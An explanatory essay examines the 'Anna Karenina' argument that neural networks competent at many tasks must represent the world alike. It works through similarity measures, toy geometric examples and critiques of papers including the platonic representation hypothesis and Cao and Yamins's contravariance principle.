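# The Anna Karenina argument that competent models must represent the world alike

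## What the Anna Karenina argument says and where it comes from

The Anna Karenina argument is that artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, must represent the world in much the same way if they are good at many things. Every task a network has to perform rules out the internal representations that can't support it, so a network that performs many tasks has few representations open to it, and two such networks will probably have similar ones. The name comes from the opening sentence of Tolstoy's novel. If the argument is right, what researchers learn by looking inside one strong model should apply to the others. Otherwise, they may have to start again with each.

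### Networks, layers and representations

A small network can be trained to sort photographs into ten classes using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures of aeroplanes, cars, ships, trucks and six kinds of animal. Each picture enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels, and passes through a series of layers made up of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed function to it (often just replacing negative values with zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. The last layer has one unit per class, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the highest activation. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until most of the answers are right. A number called the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the training pictures,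 so two seeds give two independent training runs.

Suppose a layer near the end of the network has 512 units. When the network processes a picture of a frog, the layer's 512 activations, listed in order, form a vector, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. The network's representation at that layer is the mapping from each picture to its vector. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) likens looking at one layer to taking a snapshot of activity in one region of a brain. Within a single network, similar inputs tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors for frog pictures are mostly close to one another.

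A task is a required mapping from inputs to outputs that can be used to score a network. Sorting the pictures into ten classes is a task, and so is the coarser job of telling animals from objects. The readout is the later computation that turns a representation into the task's output. In this network it is the last layer, which only takes weighted sums of the 512 activations. The readout's limits help determine which representations work for a task. The raw pixels contain everything the picture shows about the frog, but weighted sums of pixels identify frogs poorly. With an unlimited readout, any representation that kept the relevant information would work, so tasks would rule out very few representations.

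### From unhappy families to neural networks

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* opens with the line "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." Jared Diamond turned this into a general principle in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), a history of why some societies came to dominate others. He took Tolstoy to mean that a marriage must succeed in many separate respects, such as money, religion and in-laws, and can fail because of any one of them.

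Diamond applied this to large mammals. Before the twentieth century, people had domesticated only 14 species weighing over 100 pounds. Eurasia had 72 candidate species and supplied 13 of the 14, while sub-Saharan Africa had 51 candidates and supplied none. Diamond argued that a species had to be suitable in diet, growth rate, breeding in captivity, temper, tendency to panic and social structure, and that most candidates failed on at least one of these. Zebras fail on temper because they bite and don't let go, and gazelles fail on panic because they batter themselves to death against fences.

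The animals that passed all lack any disqualifying fault, but they aren't especially alike otherwise. The fourteen include the pig, the yak and the Arabian camel. So the principle by itself implies similarity only in the respects that the tests cover, which will matter for networks. The other half of Tolstoy's sentence doesn't always hold. Biologists have borrowed the phrase for the bacteria that live in the human body, expecting disturbed communities to vary more than healthy ones. *Microbiome networks and change-point analysis reveal key community changes* reports the opposite for the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where the communities varied less during flare-ups than at baseline, possibly because specific microbes cause the flare-ups.

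Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, brought the phrase to neural networks. They described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, successful networks have incompatible internal representations, even when they differ only in their random seeds. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. For example, every vision network has units that detect curves, and better networks have better curve detectors. If this scenario holds, replacing the lower layers of one successful network with those of another should do little harm, and replacing them with those of a better network should help. Their experiments mostly supported the Anna Karenina scenario.

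However, they attributed the likeness to the training procedure rather than to the tasks. They stressed that a large network has exponentially many settings of its weights that fit the training data, but training seems to favour settings with essentially the same internals. The scenario describes a possible outcome, and the argument from tasks is one explanation for it.

That explanation has two main sources. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed a version for neuroscience, which they called the contravariance principle. Huh, Cheung and colleagues then applied it to AI models in general in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), citing both Cao and Yamins and the 2021 scenario. After comparing 78 vision models, they also rewrote Tolstoy's sentence as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way."

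### The argument in steps

Huh and colleagues call their version the multitask scaling hypothesis. They write that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for any smaller number, so they expect fewer possible solutions as models become more general. They apply the same reasoning to training data, since each example adds a constraint. They also note that one training objective can contain many tasks. Their example is predicting the next word of arbitrary text, which requires grammar, facts and some arithmetic.

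Set out in full, the argument needs these steps:

1. A task constrains the representation. From some representations the available readout can't produce the right outputs, and a network that has one of these fails.
2. More tasks constrain more. A network competent at all of them needs a representation that every one of them permits, so a new task can remove candidates and never adds any.
3. Given enough tasks, few representations remain.
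4. The few that remain resemble one another.
5. So networks that are competent at many tasks have similar representations.

The picture classifier shows how added tasks begin to eliminate representations. If the network only has to tell animals from objects, it can represent all cats and dogs as the same point. Having to sort pictures into ten classes rules that out. If the network must also report which way the animal is facing, any representation that discards the difference between left and right is ruled out too.

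The argument's step from few representations to similar ones is easy to miss. The multitask scaling hypothesis covers only how many representations survive, and those few could still differ widely, just as Diamond's short list of domesticated animals includes both the pig and the camel.

Huh and colleagues propose two further causes of convergence. Their capacity hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely to reach a shared representation, because a larger range of functions is more likely to include the best one. Their simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks favor simple fits to the data, and do so more strongly as they grow. Either could make strong models alike even if adding tasks ruled out almost no representations. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers often aim for human-like systems and that designs suited to the available hardware tend to succeed, which could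 have the same effect. Similarity among strong models is therefore weak evidence for the argument from tasks unless the comparison varies the tasks and holds the other factors constant.

### Alike and true

The Anna Karenina scenario asserts only that competent models are alike. People who discuss convergence often conflate this with a second claim, that what the models have in common is a correct model of the world. The platonic representation hypothesis asserts both. Huh and colleagues explicitly describe it as the Anna Karenina scenario plus the claim that the shared representation reflects "a statistical model of the underlying reality", by which they mean the probabilities with which events in the world occur together.

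Either claim can be true without the other. If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass, strong models trained on that set might all represent grass as part of what makes a cow, and they would then be alike but wrong. Quanta Magazine makes the general point that models trained on the same data can grow more similar just by getting better at capturing that data's quirks. Convergence is better evidence that models are representing the world when they were trained on different datasets, and better still when they were trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Representations can also be accurate without being alike. For example, two accurate maps of the Earth in different projections can carry the same information but show countries at different relative sizes.

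For the claim about truth Huh and colleagues have a separate argument, and it doesn't depend on piling up tasks. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and each picture or description belongs to exactly one event. A model learns by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such a model can do is to arrange its vectors so that the dot product of any two (multiply matching entries, then add up) equals, apart from a constant,

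$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two observations. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would bring them together. Since pictures and descriptions correspond one to one with events, the co-occurrence figures are the same for both. A picture model and a text model would therefore arrive at the same table of similarities, and the table would be a fact about the events themselves.

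The argument's weak point is its assumption of a one-to-one correspondence. Huh and colleagues admit that this fails in practice, because a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. The computer scientist Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in their main test contain very similar information by design, while most data has features that are hard to translate. Huh and colleagues fall back on the claim that a poorer source of information will align with a richer one only up to a limit set by the information they share. That seems reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that models converge on a single shared picture of reality.

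### Four ways to measure likeness

To measure whether two networks represent the world alike, researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to both and compare the two resulting sets of vectors. Comparing the networks unit by unit is unworkable as a default because the order of units is arbitrary, so the seventh unit of one network has no special relation to the seventh unit of another. The vectors form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit, and each column's average is subtracted before the comparison. The resulting score is the alignment of the two representations. Four measures are used most in this debate, and each is insensitive to some differences between representations.

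**Linear fit.** Find the linear map $B$ that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, and report the share of variance that it accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \min_B \frac{\lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table. A score of 1 means that a linear readout can recover everything in $X$ from $Y$. The score for predicting $Y$ from $X$ may be quite different. Linear fit does not depend on how prominent the information is in $Y$. Shrinking one of $Y$'s directions a thousandfold changes nothing, since $B$ can stretch it back. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure with this kind of invariance cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because a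 linear map can then fit anything. Scoring the fit on inputs not used to find $B$ guards against this.

**Linear CKA.** Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed as a remedy, skips the fitting. For each network, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, so that the table records which inputs the network treats as similar. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, with each table read as one long vector. It works out as

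$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or rescaling all of it leaves the score alone, while stretching a single direction changes it. Each direction counts in proportion to its variance in both networks, so CKA all but ignores directions in which the activations vary little, however much a task may depend on them. It also counts variation that no task depends on. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, although the later layers could simply disregard the noise.

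**Mutual nearest neighbours** measures how much two networks agree on which inputs are close together. For each input, it finds the $k$ inputs with the closest vectors in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used the ten nearest of about a thousand, for which chance gives roughly 0.01. The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, their distances, or anything outside the lists. Huh and colleagues regard that as a merit, because how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation may not matter much. They also report that they tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend toward alignment, so they chose this measure knowing that another had given weaker support.

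**Stitching** joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small layer, usually linear. Only this joining layer is trained, and the score is how much worse the hybrid does than the network that supplied the upper layers. Unlike the other three scores, this one has meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy. It doesn't capture anything the upper layers don't use, so each result applies to only one task. The result also depends on the direction of the swap, because good lower layers may improve a weak network while weak lower layers harm a good one. A powerful joining layer could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching in an untrained network, and the hybrid did badly, especially when the join came late.

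These measures can disagree widely. In an invented example, two representations share one direction with variance 100, and each has fifty more directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. Linear CKA gives 0.995, which suggests the representations are nearly identical, but a linear fit accounts for only two thirds of the variance. If a thousand inputs are normally distributed along every direction, the two representations agree on average on only a few per cent of each input's ten nearest neighbours, because so many inputs are close together on the shared direction that the other fifty directions determine which are closest. Stitching loses no performance if the upper layers use only the shared direction, but it fails if they depend on the other fifty.

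## How each added task excludes representations, and whether those left are alike

The argument's first steps can be put in terms of sets. Write $R_1$ for the set of all representations that support task 1, meaning that the available readout can turn them into the right outputs, $R_2$ for those that support task 2, and so on. A model that performs $N$ tasks from one representation needs a member of the intersection:

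$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_N$$

Each added task shrinks the set of representations that support every task, or leaves it unchanged. Requiring higher accuracy on an old task has the same effect, since every representation that supports 95% accuracy also supports 90%. This also holds for a network that keeps its tasks in separate parts, because the layer as a whole still has to contain the information required for each task.

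The intersection stays the same size if the old tasks already imply the new one. For example, if a linear readout can give the right score for each of ten classes, it can also tell animals from objects by adding the scores of the six animal classes, so the coarser task excludes nothing. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much they constrain the representation. The intersection can also become empty if no representation that fits in the network supports every task.

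Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so the solutions to the harder task are a subset of the solutions to the easier one. They describe it as a tautology that more constraints leave fewer solutions. Many pairs of tasks can't be ranked this way. Recognising shapes, for example, is neither harder nor easier than recognising colours, because a system could do either without the other.

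### Four objects in groups

A network might represent four objects: a red triangle, a red circle, a blue triangle and a blue circle. In the crudest description, its representation sorts them into groups, and the network can tell two objects apart only if they are in different groups. Objects in the same group have the same vector, and those in different groups have different vectors. There are 15 ways to group four objects, from one group of four to four groups of one.

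A grouping lets a network tell triangles from circles if it never puts a triangle with a circle. Four groupings meet this condition. One pairs the triangles and pairs the circles, one pairs only the triangles, one pairs only the circles, and one keeps all four objects apart. Telling red from blue also leaves four groupings, but only the one that keeps every object apart supports both tasks. The first task therefore cuts the 15 groupings to 4, and adding the second cuts them to 1. The Anna Karenina argument succeeds completely in this case, because any two networks that can report both shape and colour must group the objects identically.

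A third task, exclusive or (XOR), is to report whether exactly one of "triangle" and "red" is true of the object. The answer is yes for the red circle and the blue triangle and no for the other two. On its own, this task permits four groupings, though not the same four as shape or colour. But it permits the only grouping left after the shape and colour tasks, so adding it excludes nothing.

### Four objects in space

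A grouping doesn't specify where the network places the objects. Suppose each object has a position and the readout must be linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and adds a constant. The readout must also output exactly +1 for yes and −1 for no. The required outputs are as follows.

| Object | Triangle? | Red? | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | +1 | +1 | −1 |
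| Red circle | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Blue triangle | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the objects lie on a line, the readout has only one coordinate, and no single coordinate can produce both the shape column and the colour column. A square can produce both if each object sits at the position given by its entries for shape and colour. The red triangle is then at (1, 1) and the blue circle at (−1, −1), and each readout only has to copy one coordinate. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses the same square, also with two shapes and two colours, to illustrate a representation that keeps two features separate.

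The square fails on the third task. If the readout is $ax + by + c$, its outputs for the red triangle and the blue circle add up to $2c$, as do its outputs for the red circle and the blue triangle. But the task requires the first sum to be −2 and the second to be +2. Other flat arrangements fail too, because a plane has only two independent coordinates and the three tasks need three.

If four points don't lie in a plane, and so form the corners of a tetrahedron, the readout can match any four required outputs. It has four adjustable numbers, three weights and a constant, and the four equations they must satisfy always have a solution for such points. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes adding dimensions as the traditional solution to problems like exclusive or.

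So the third task, which excluded nothing when only the grouping mattered, now excludes the square and every other flat representation. No further task on these four objects can exclude any tetrahedron, since tetrahedra support every possible set of outputs.

### Whether the tetrahedra are alike

A linear map plus a shift turns any tetrahedron into any other. By linear fit, then, all the survivors are perfectly alike, and the argument seems to have reached its conclusion. Linear CKA gives a different picture. Take the regular tetrahedron whose coordinates are the three columns of the table, and stretch it threefold, either along the third axis (the one for "exactly one?") or along the shape axis. These are the scores, with linear fit given in both directions:

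| Pair | Linear CKA | Fit of first from second | Fit of second from first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square; regular tetrahedron | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Regular tetrahedron; stretched on third axis | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Square; stretched on third axis | 0.16 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Stretched on shape axis; stretched on third axis | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |

By CKA, the regular tetrahedron is closer to the square, which can't support the third task, than to a stretched tetrahedron that supports the same tasks as the regular one. Nearest neighbours can differ even more. No object has the same nearest neighbour in the tetrahedron stretched along the shape axis as in the one stretched along the third axis. In the first, each object's nearest neighbour is the other object of the same shape. In the second, the red triangle's nearest neighbour is the blue circle, which shares neither its shape nor its colour.

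The same is true with more than four objects. If a representation supports some tasks through linear readouts, so does every stretched or skewed version of it, because the readout can undo the distortion. As long as the tasks need at least two dimensions, stretching two versions in different directions can bring the linear CKA between them arbitrarily close to zero, however many tasks are added. If readouts are linear and otherwise unlimited, tasks can at most force representations to match up to a linear map plus a shift. Tasks can't by themselves explain why nearest neighbours match more closely across strong models, which is the evidence Huh and colleagues rely on.

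Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, trace the disagreement between measures to different assumptions about the readout. Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of $M$ inputs. For a network with activations $X$, they choose the readout weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\, z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2}\, w^\top G\, w$$

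The first term rewards outputs that match the targets, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix $G$. The same is done for a second network, and the dot product of the two networks' outputs is averaged over random targets. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, this average, once normalised, equals linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the outputs, the result is a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method that ignores stretching and treats all tetrahedra as identical. CCA therefore compares what a linear readout could extract from two representations, while linear CKA compares what it could extract with small weights.

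The figure of 0.70 follows directly. When weights are costly, the best readout responds to each direction in proportion to its variance, so a threefold stretch makes the response nine times as strong. On the tasks of shape, colour and exactly one, the regular tetrahedron gives responses of 1, 1 and 1, and the stretched one gives 1, 1 and 9. The cosine between these two lists is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 9}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{83}} \approx 0.70$$

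The square's responses are 1, 1 and 0, which gives a CKA of 0.82. Because CKA averages over tasks, a score can look high despite complete failure on one task in three. Harvey and colleagues also show how to calculate the agreement on the worst possible task, which is zero for the square and the regular tetrahedron.

### Fewer solutions can be less alike

The problems so far have been with the measure, but the argument has a gap whichever measure one picks, because a smaller set can have more varied members than a larger one.

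Suppose ten representations support a task and a single number describes each of them, so the distance between two is the difference between their numbers. Eight are at 0, one is at −1 and one is at +1. Of the 45 pairs, 28 are at distance 0, 16 are at distance 1 and one is at distance 2, so the average distance is 18/45, or 0.4. If an added task excludes the eight at 0, the set shrinks from ten members to two, but the average distance rises to 2.

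This could plausibly happen to real networks. Suppose most networks trained to tell ships from frogs check for a blue background. If the training pictures then include frogs in water and ships in dry dock, that check stops working, and some networks might use outlines instead while others use texture. The harder task has fewer solutions, but it excludes the ones most networks shared.

Because the sets of solutions are nested, adding a task can't increase the largest distance between any two solutions, since every pair that remains was already there. But the largest distance needn't fall. In the example it stays at 2, and among the tetrahedra, pairs with a linear CKA near zero remain after all the tasks have been applied. Experiments usually report an average over a handful of trained networks, and that average can rise or fall even when the sets are nested.

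Cao and Yamins treat the size of a solution set and its variability as one quantity. They define the set's dispersion as "how large and variable" the set of successful parameter settings can be, and they expect harder tasks to reduce it. Their definition of difficulty does imply that a harder task has no larger a solution set, but it implies nothing about how variable that set is. It would be clearer to use "dispersion" only for variability. They then infer that any two systems that can do a difficult task will be similar in the ways relevant to its function. This inference depends on a further premise, that success at such a task takes just the right components in just the right arrangement. The premise may well be true of recognising objects in natural scenes, but it has to be shown for each task, and it doesn't follow from the definition of difficulty. Some theorems give conditions under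 which the inference is valid, mainly limits on the size of the network. Cao and Yamins call their strategy a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Mol*, present the same leap as the consequence of a theorem. They adapted a language model to 15 chemistry tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction or describing a molecule in words. The theorem correctly states that the solution set for more tasks lies inside the solution set for fewer. It also states that if the added tasks all have different solution sets, each addition makes the intersection strictly smaller, which is false. In the example of the four objects, "exactly one?" permits a different set of groupings from shape or colour, but it rules out no further groupings once both are in place. The same is probably true of some chemistry tasks, since Hu and colleagues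 describe predicting a reaction's solvent and predicting its catalyst as subsets of predicting its reagents.

They conclude from the theorem that the representations learned from $n-1$ tasks and from $n$ tasks will grow more similar as $n$ increases. But the proof only establishes which sets contain which, and uses no measure of similarity.

Hu and colleagues also tested the conclusion by training Omni-Mol on one, two, four and eight tasks and comparing the resulting models by mutual nearest neighbours. Similarity rose with the number of tasks. InstructMol, an earlier chemistry model, showed the opposite trend in the same comparison. The theorem is about tasks, not network designs, so it applies to both models and can't explain why only one of them converged. Hu and colleagues suggest that conflicts between tasks kept InstructMol from reaching a universal representation. That may be right,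 but they report that its performance on reagent prediction, the task for which they plot the trend, declined only beyond eight tasks, while its representations were already drifting apart with eight or fewer.

Even Omni-Mol's rising scores are weak evidence about solution sets. Measuring the dispersion of a solution set requires several networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds, but Hu and colleagues used a single seed and compared models trained on different numbers of tasks. The step from two tasks to four added solvent and catalyst prediction, which reagent prediction may already cover. All versions of the model shared the same frozen language model, which would make them fairly similar from the start. The comparison pooled vectors from all the layers before looking for neighbours, so part of each score may reflect agreement about layers rather than molecules.

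### Limits on the readout

With an unrestricted readout, tasks exclude only representations that lose needed information, so even raw pixels would work. The groupings of the four objects describe this case, because what such a readout can compute depends only on which inputs share a vector. Once the tasks require a network to give every input a different vector, further tasks exclude nothing, and the vectors can be anywhere as long as they differ. The argument therefore needs limits on the readout, and the strength of its conclusion depends on those limits.

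Whether a representation supports a task can depend on the readout. In the navigation task that *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* analyses, the direction of the reward depends on the exclusive or of two cues. A nonlinear readout can recover that direction from neurons that each respond to only one of the cues, but a linear readout can't.

*Learning Model Bias* (2019) makes a similar point about networks that learn several tasks using one shared part and a separate output network for each task. If the output networks have far more weights than the shared part, the shared part contributes little and the network in effect learns each task independently. If the shared part has far more weights, each example from any task provides full information for training the shared part.

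Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 stitching experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in which the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. In a deep network, tasks should constrain early layers least, because the readout from an early layer is most of the network, while the readout from the last hidden layer is usually a single linear map. So something other than tasks ruling out alternatives probably makes early layers alike, perhaps the statistics of natural images or the design of the networks.

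A linear readout isn't much of a limit either if the layer has many units and there are few inputs. Four points placed at random in three dimensions almost never lie in a plane, so nearly every arrangement of the four objects supports all three tasks, and the arrangements that the third task excludes have zero volume. This is awkward for the multitask scaling hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues argue that the volume of suitable representations must shrink as tasks and data accumulate. By the same reasoning, a linear readout from a layer of 512 units can generally produce any outputs for up to 513 inputs. The tasks constrain such a layer only when there are more inputs than that (CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures), or when the readout must work on inputs that weren't used to choose its weights.

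Requiring a readout to work on new inputs can exclude many representations. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* tests this kind of transfer by training a linear readout to report shape on red objects only, then testing it on blue ones. The readout transfers perfectly with the square, but with the regular tetrahedron, the readout with the smallest weights does no better than chance. Going from the red circle to the red triangle changes both the shape coordinate and the third coordinate, so the readout uses both. Among blue objects the third coordinate changes in the opposite direction, and the two contributions cancel. If the third axis is stretched, the readout reports the wrong shape for blue objects. Transfer succeeds if the third axis is shorter than the shape axis, so this requirement constrains the proportions that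 exact readouts leave free.

Loosening the output requirement allows more representations. If the readout only has to give a positive number for yes and a negative one for no, three objects can lie at the corners of a flat triangle with the fourth inside it, and the readout can still answer shape, colour and "exactly one?". The remaining representations then include both flat and solid arrangements, so even linear fit no longer gives every pair a perfect score in both directions.

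But limits on size can fix the geometry completely. Suppose the squared weights of each task's readout sum to at most 1, and the four points' average squared distance from their centre is at most 3. A short axis needs large weights, and a long axis raises the average squared distance. The only arrangement that satisfies both limits and supports all three tasks is the regular tetrahedron from the table, in any orientation or mirror image. Any two networks would then have a linear CKA of 1, so the argument succeeds by a much stricter measure than linear fit. But if the distance limit rises from 3 to 11 and the tasks stay the same, the tetrahedron stretched threefold along the third axis is possible again.

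### Which solutions training reaches

A solution set contains every representation that would work, but experiments examine only those that training finds. Suppose only the representations at −1 and +1 are left, and training ends at +1 in 99 runs out of 100. Two independent runs will then be about 0.04 apart on average, even though the two solutions are still 2 apart. Excluding a thousand solutions also makes no difference to the average if training would never have reached them.

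Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyze a case where the likeness between two networks comes entirely from training. They study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, placed between fixed matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger network. The two networks can differ in width and depth, and each can receive its own invertible linear recoding of the inputs. Both learn the same linear mapping from examples with random noise in the outputs.

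Almost all the optimal solutions to this problem have representations that don't match. If you multiply one layer's weights in an optimal network by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the two changes cancel. The network's output stays the same, but the representation between the layers is different. Both networks perform equally well, so the task doesn't favor either representation.

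Training is more likely to reach some of the remaining representations than others. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in finite steps, each based on a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on the average squared gradient, where the gradient measures how steeply the error on an example changes with the weights. Scaling up one layer's weights reduces that layer's gradient and increases its neighbour's, so the penalty is smallest at a particular balance between the two. Ziyin and Chuang prove that when every layer is in balance, any layer of one network has the same table of dot products as any layer of the other, apart from a constant factor. One task is then enough for perfect alignment as measured by linear CKA.

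The proof covers only linear networks and an approximation to real training, and it requires noise that doesn't depend on the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that perfect alignment is no longer attainable when the outputs are a generic function of the inputs. Still, the proof gives a clear case of networks ending up alike although the task left them free to differ. Huh and colleagues also accept that models can learn the same mapping on the training data and still develop distinct internal representations. They appeal to simplicity bias to explain why large models don't develop them.

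The obvious experiment is to train networks from several random seeds on each of several sets of tasks, and see whether their representations become more alike as tasks are added. If they do, the added tasks may have made the full set of possible solutions less varied, or they may only have changed which solutions training finds. Telling these apart requires a search for solutions that ordinary training would miss, for instance by training a second network to solve the same tasks while penalising any resemblance to the first.

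## The contravariance principle in models of the brain

Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects, without neural data, can predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. If these networks do resemble the primate visual system, quirks of the standard training method can't be the whole reason, because that system is living tissue shaped by evolution and experience.

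### Recognition accuracy and neural prediction in 2014

Primates recognise objects with the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many neurons in V1 respond to edges, while a linear readout of IT activity can recover an object's category, position, size and pose. By the early 2010s researchers had good models of V1, but they had little success predicting how neurons in V4 and IT would respond to new pictures.

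In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded how 168 sites in macaque IT responded to 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, against an unrelated background. They ran the same images through thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear readout classified the objects by category and how well weighted sums of the output activations predicted the IT responses. They fitted the weights on some images and tested the predictions on others.

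These networks were small, with one to three layers and random filters. The team varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds at which units respond. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, recognition accuracy correlated with IT prediction at 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for high accuracy, the correlation was 0.78. The most accurate of these were as good at predicting IT as networks from a search for IT prediction itself.

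The team then built a larger, four-layer network that recognised objects about as well as a readout from the IT recordings. The network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the part that isn't random variation between viewings), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers also predicted V4 well.

Yamins and colleagues also tested an ideal observer, a hypothetical model that is given the correct category of every image. It recognises objects perfectly but predicted IT much less well than the four-layer network did, so the task alone permits representations that are quite unlike IT. Yamins and colleagues concluded that a good match requires both high accuracy and a brain-like layered design.

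### Two animals as the standard of likeness

Whether 48.5% is a lot depends on how well one monkey's IT predicts another's. Cao and Yamins argue that a model only has to match an animal's brain as closely as another animal's brain does, using the same kind of mapping. Matching neurons one to one might work in the retina, but it is almost certainly too strict for IT, where each animal's experience shapes its neurons. They therefore provisionally accept linear maps for V4 and IT. To justify this, they note that the same area in two monkeys is much more similar up to a linear map than two different areas in one monkey.

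They also admit that linear maps are probably too loose. Some regions of IT contain many neurons that respond mainly to faces, and a linear map can freely exaggerate or shrink their share. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), on which Yamins is a corresponding author, develops the idea by looking for the strictest class of mappings that still accurately predicts one animal's neural responses from another's. It reports that researchers still have little consensus on the correct way to compare models with brains.

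By this standard, the networks of the 2010s look impressive. Cao and Yamins put the correlation between model and IT at about 0.7, or half the variance. They put the correlation between two animals at about 0.8, citing unpublished work. From this they derive a corrected correlation of 0.93, or 87% of the variance. But 0.7 divided by 0.8 is only about 0.88, or a little under 80% of the variance, so their figure seems too high unless they made a further correction.

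### Why a harder task should give a better model

Cao and Yamins set out their explanation in the second of two companion papers, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2024. Brains and networks perform the same hard task, and harder tasks have fewer solutions, a relationship called "contravariance". They therefore argue that a harder task should make it easier to find a model that matches the brain.

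They contrast two tasks. One is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. The other is to tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. A huge variety of networks could tell the shapes apart, so success is weak evidence that a network resembles visual cortex. Far fewer can sort the photographs, so a network that can is more likely to work as the brain does.

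The example doesn't strictly fit their definition, under which A is harder than B if every solution to A also solves B. A network that sorts photographs has no output for the two shapes, and it might do badly on plain drawings. It could probably tell the two shapes apart with a new linear readout, but someone has to check that. The 2014 images fit the definition better, because a system that recognises objects in every position, size and orientation also recognises them in one standard view.

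Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and a tautology can't explain why IT neurons respond as they do. The explanation depends on two factual claims, that object recognition is hard enough for its remaining solutions to be alike and that the brain and the network face the same task.

To support the claim about hardness, they point out that researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding some that worked. This shows that solutions are rare among the approaches tried, but not that the solutions are alike. They also say that evolution and computer vision reached similar solutions independently. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the two weren't fully independent, because the engineers used designs that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier.

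Brains and networks face only roughly the same task. Animals need to know where an object is and how it is oriented, and their brains have to grow from an embryo and run on little energy. Cao and Yamins accept this and expect solutions to differ to the extent that tasks and resources differ. That is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to refute, since a good match supports it and anyone can blame a poor match on the wrong choice of task.

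A fairer test would specify the brain area's task in advance and compare networks trained on that task with networks trained on others. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* provides some of this evidence. For most training tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later in the network than the layer that best predicted V1, as in the brain. But networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points matched both areas best at the same layer, and so did an untrained network of the same design. So the design alone doesn't produce the brain's ordering, and only some training tasks lead to it.

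### Four evolutionary histories

Even if a brain performs a task well, its way of doing so may be an accident of history. Cao and Yamins distinguish four possibilities.

| Case | Kinds of solution that would work | What evolution produced | Should a model resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, which evolution could reach by only one path | That one, once | Yes |
| Convergent | One, which evolution could reach by several paths | That one, in distantly related animals | Yes |
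| Contingent | Several | Only one of them | No |
| Multiple | Several | Several of them | No |

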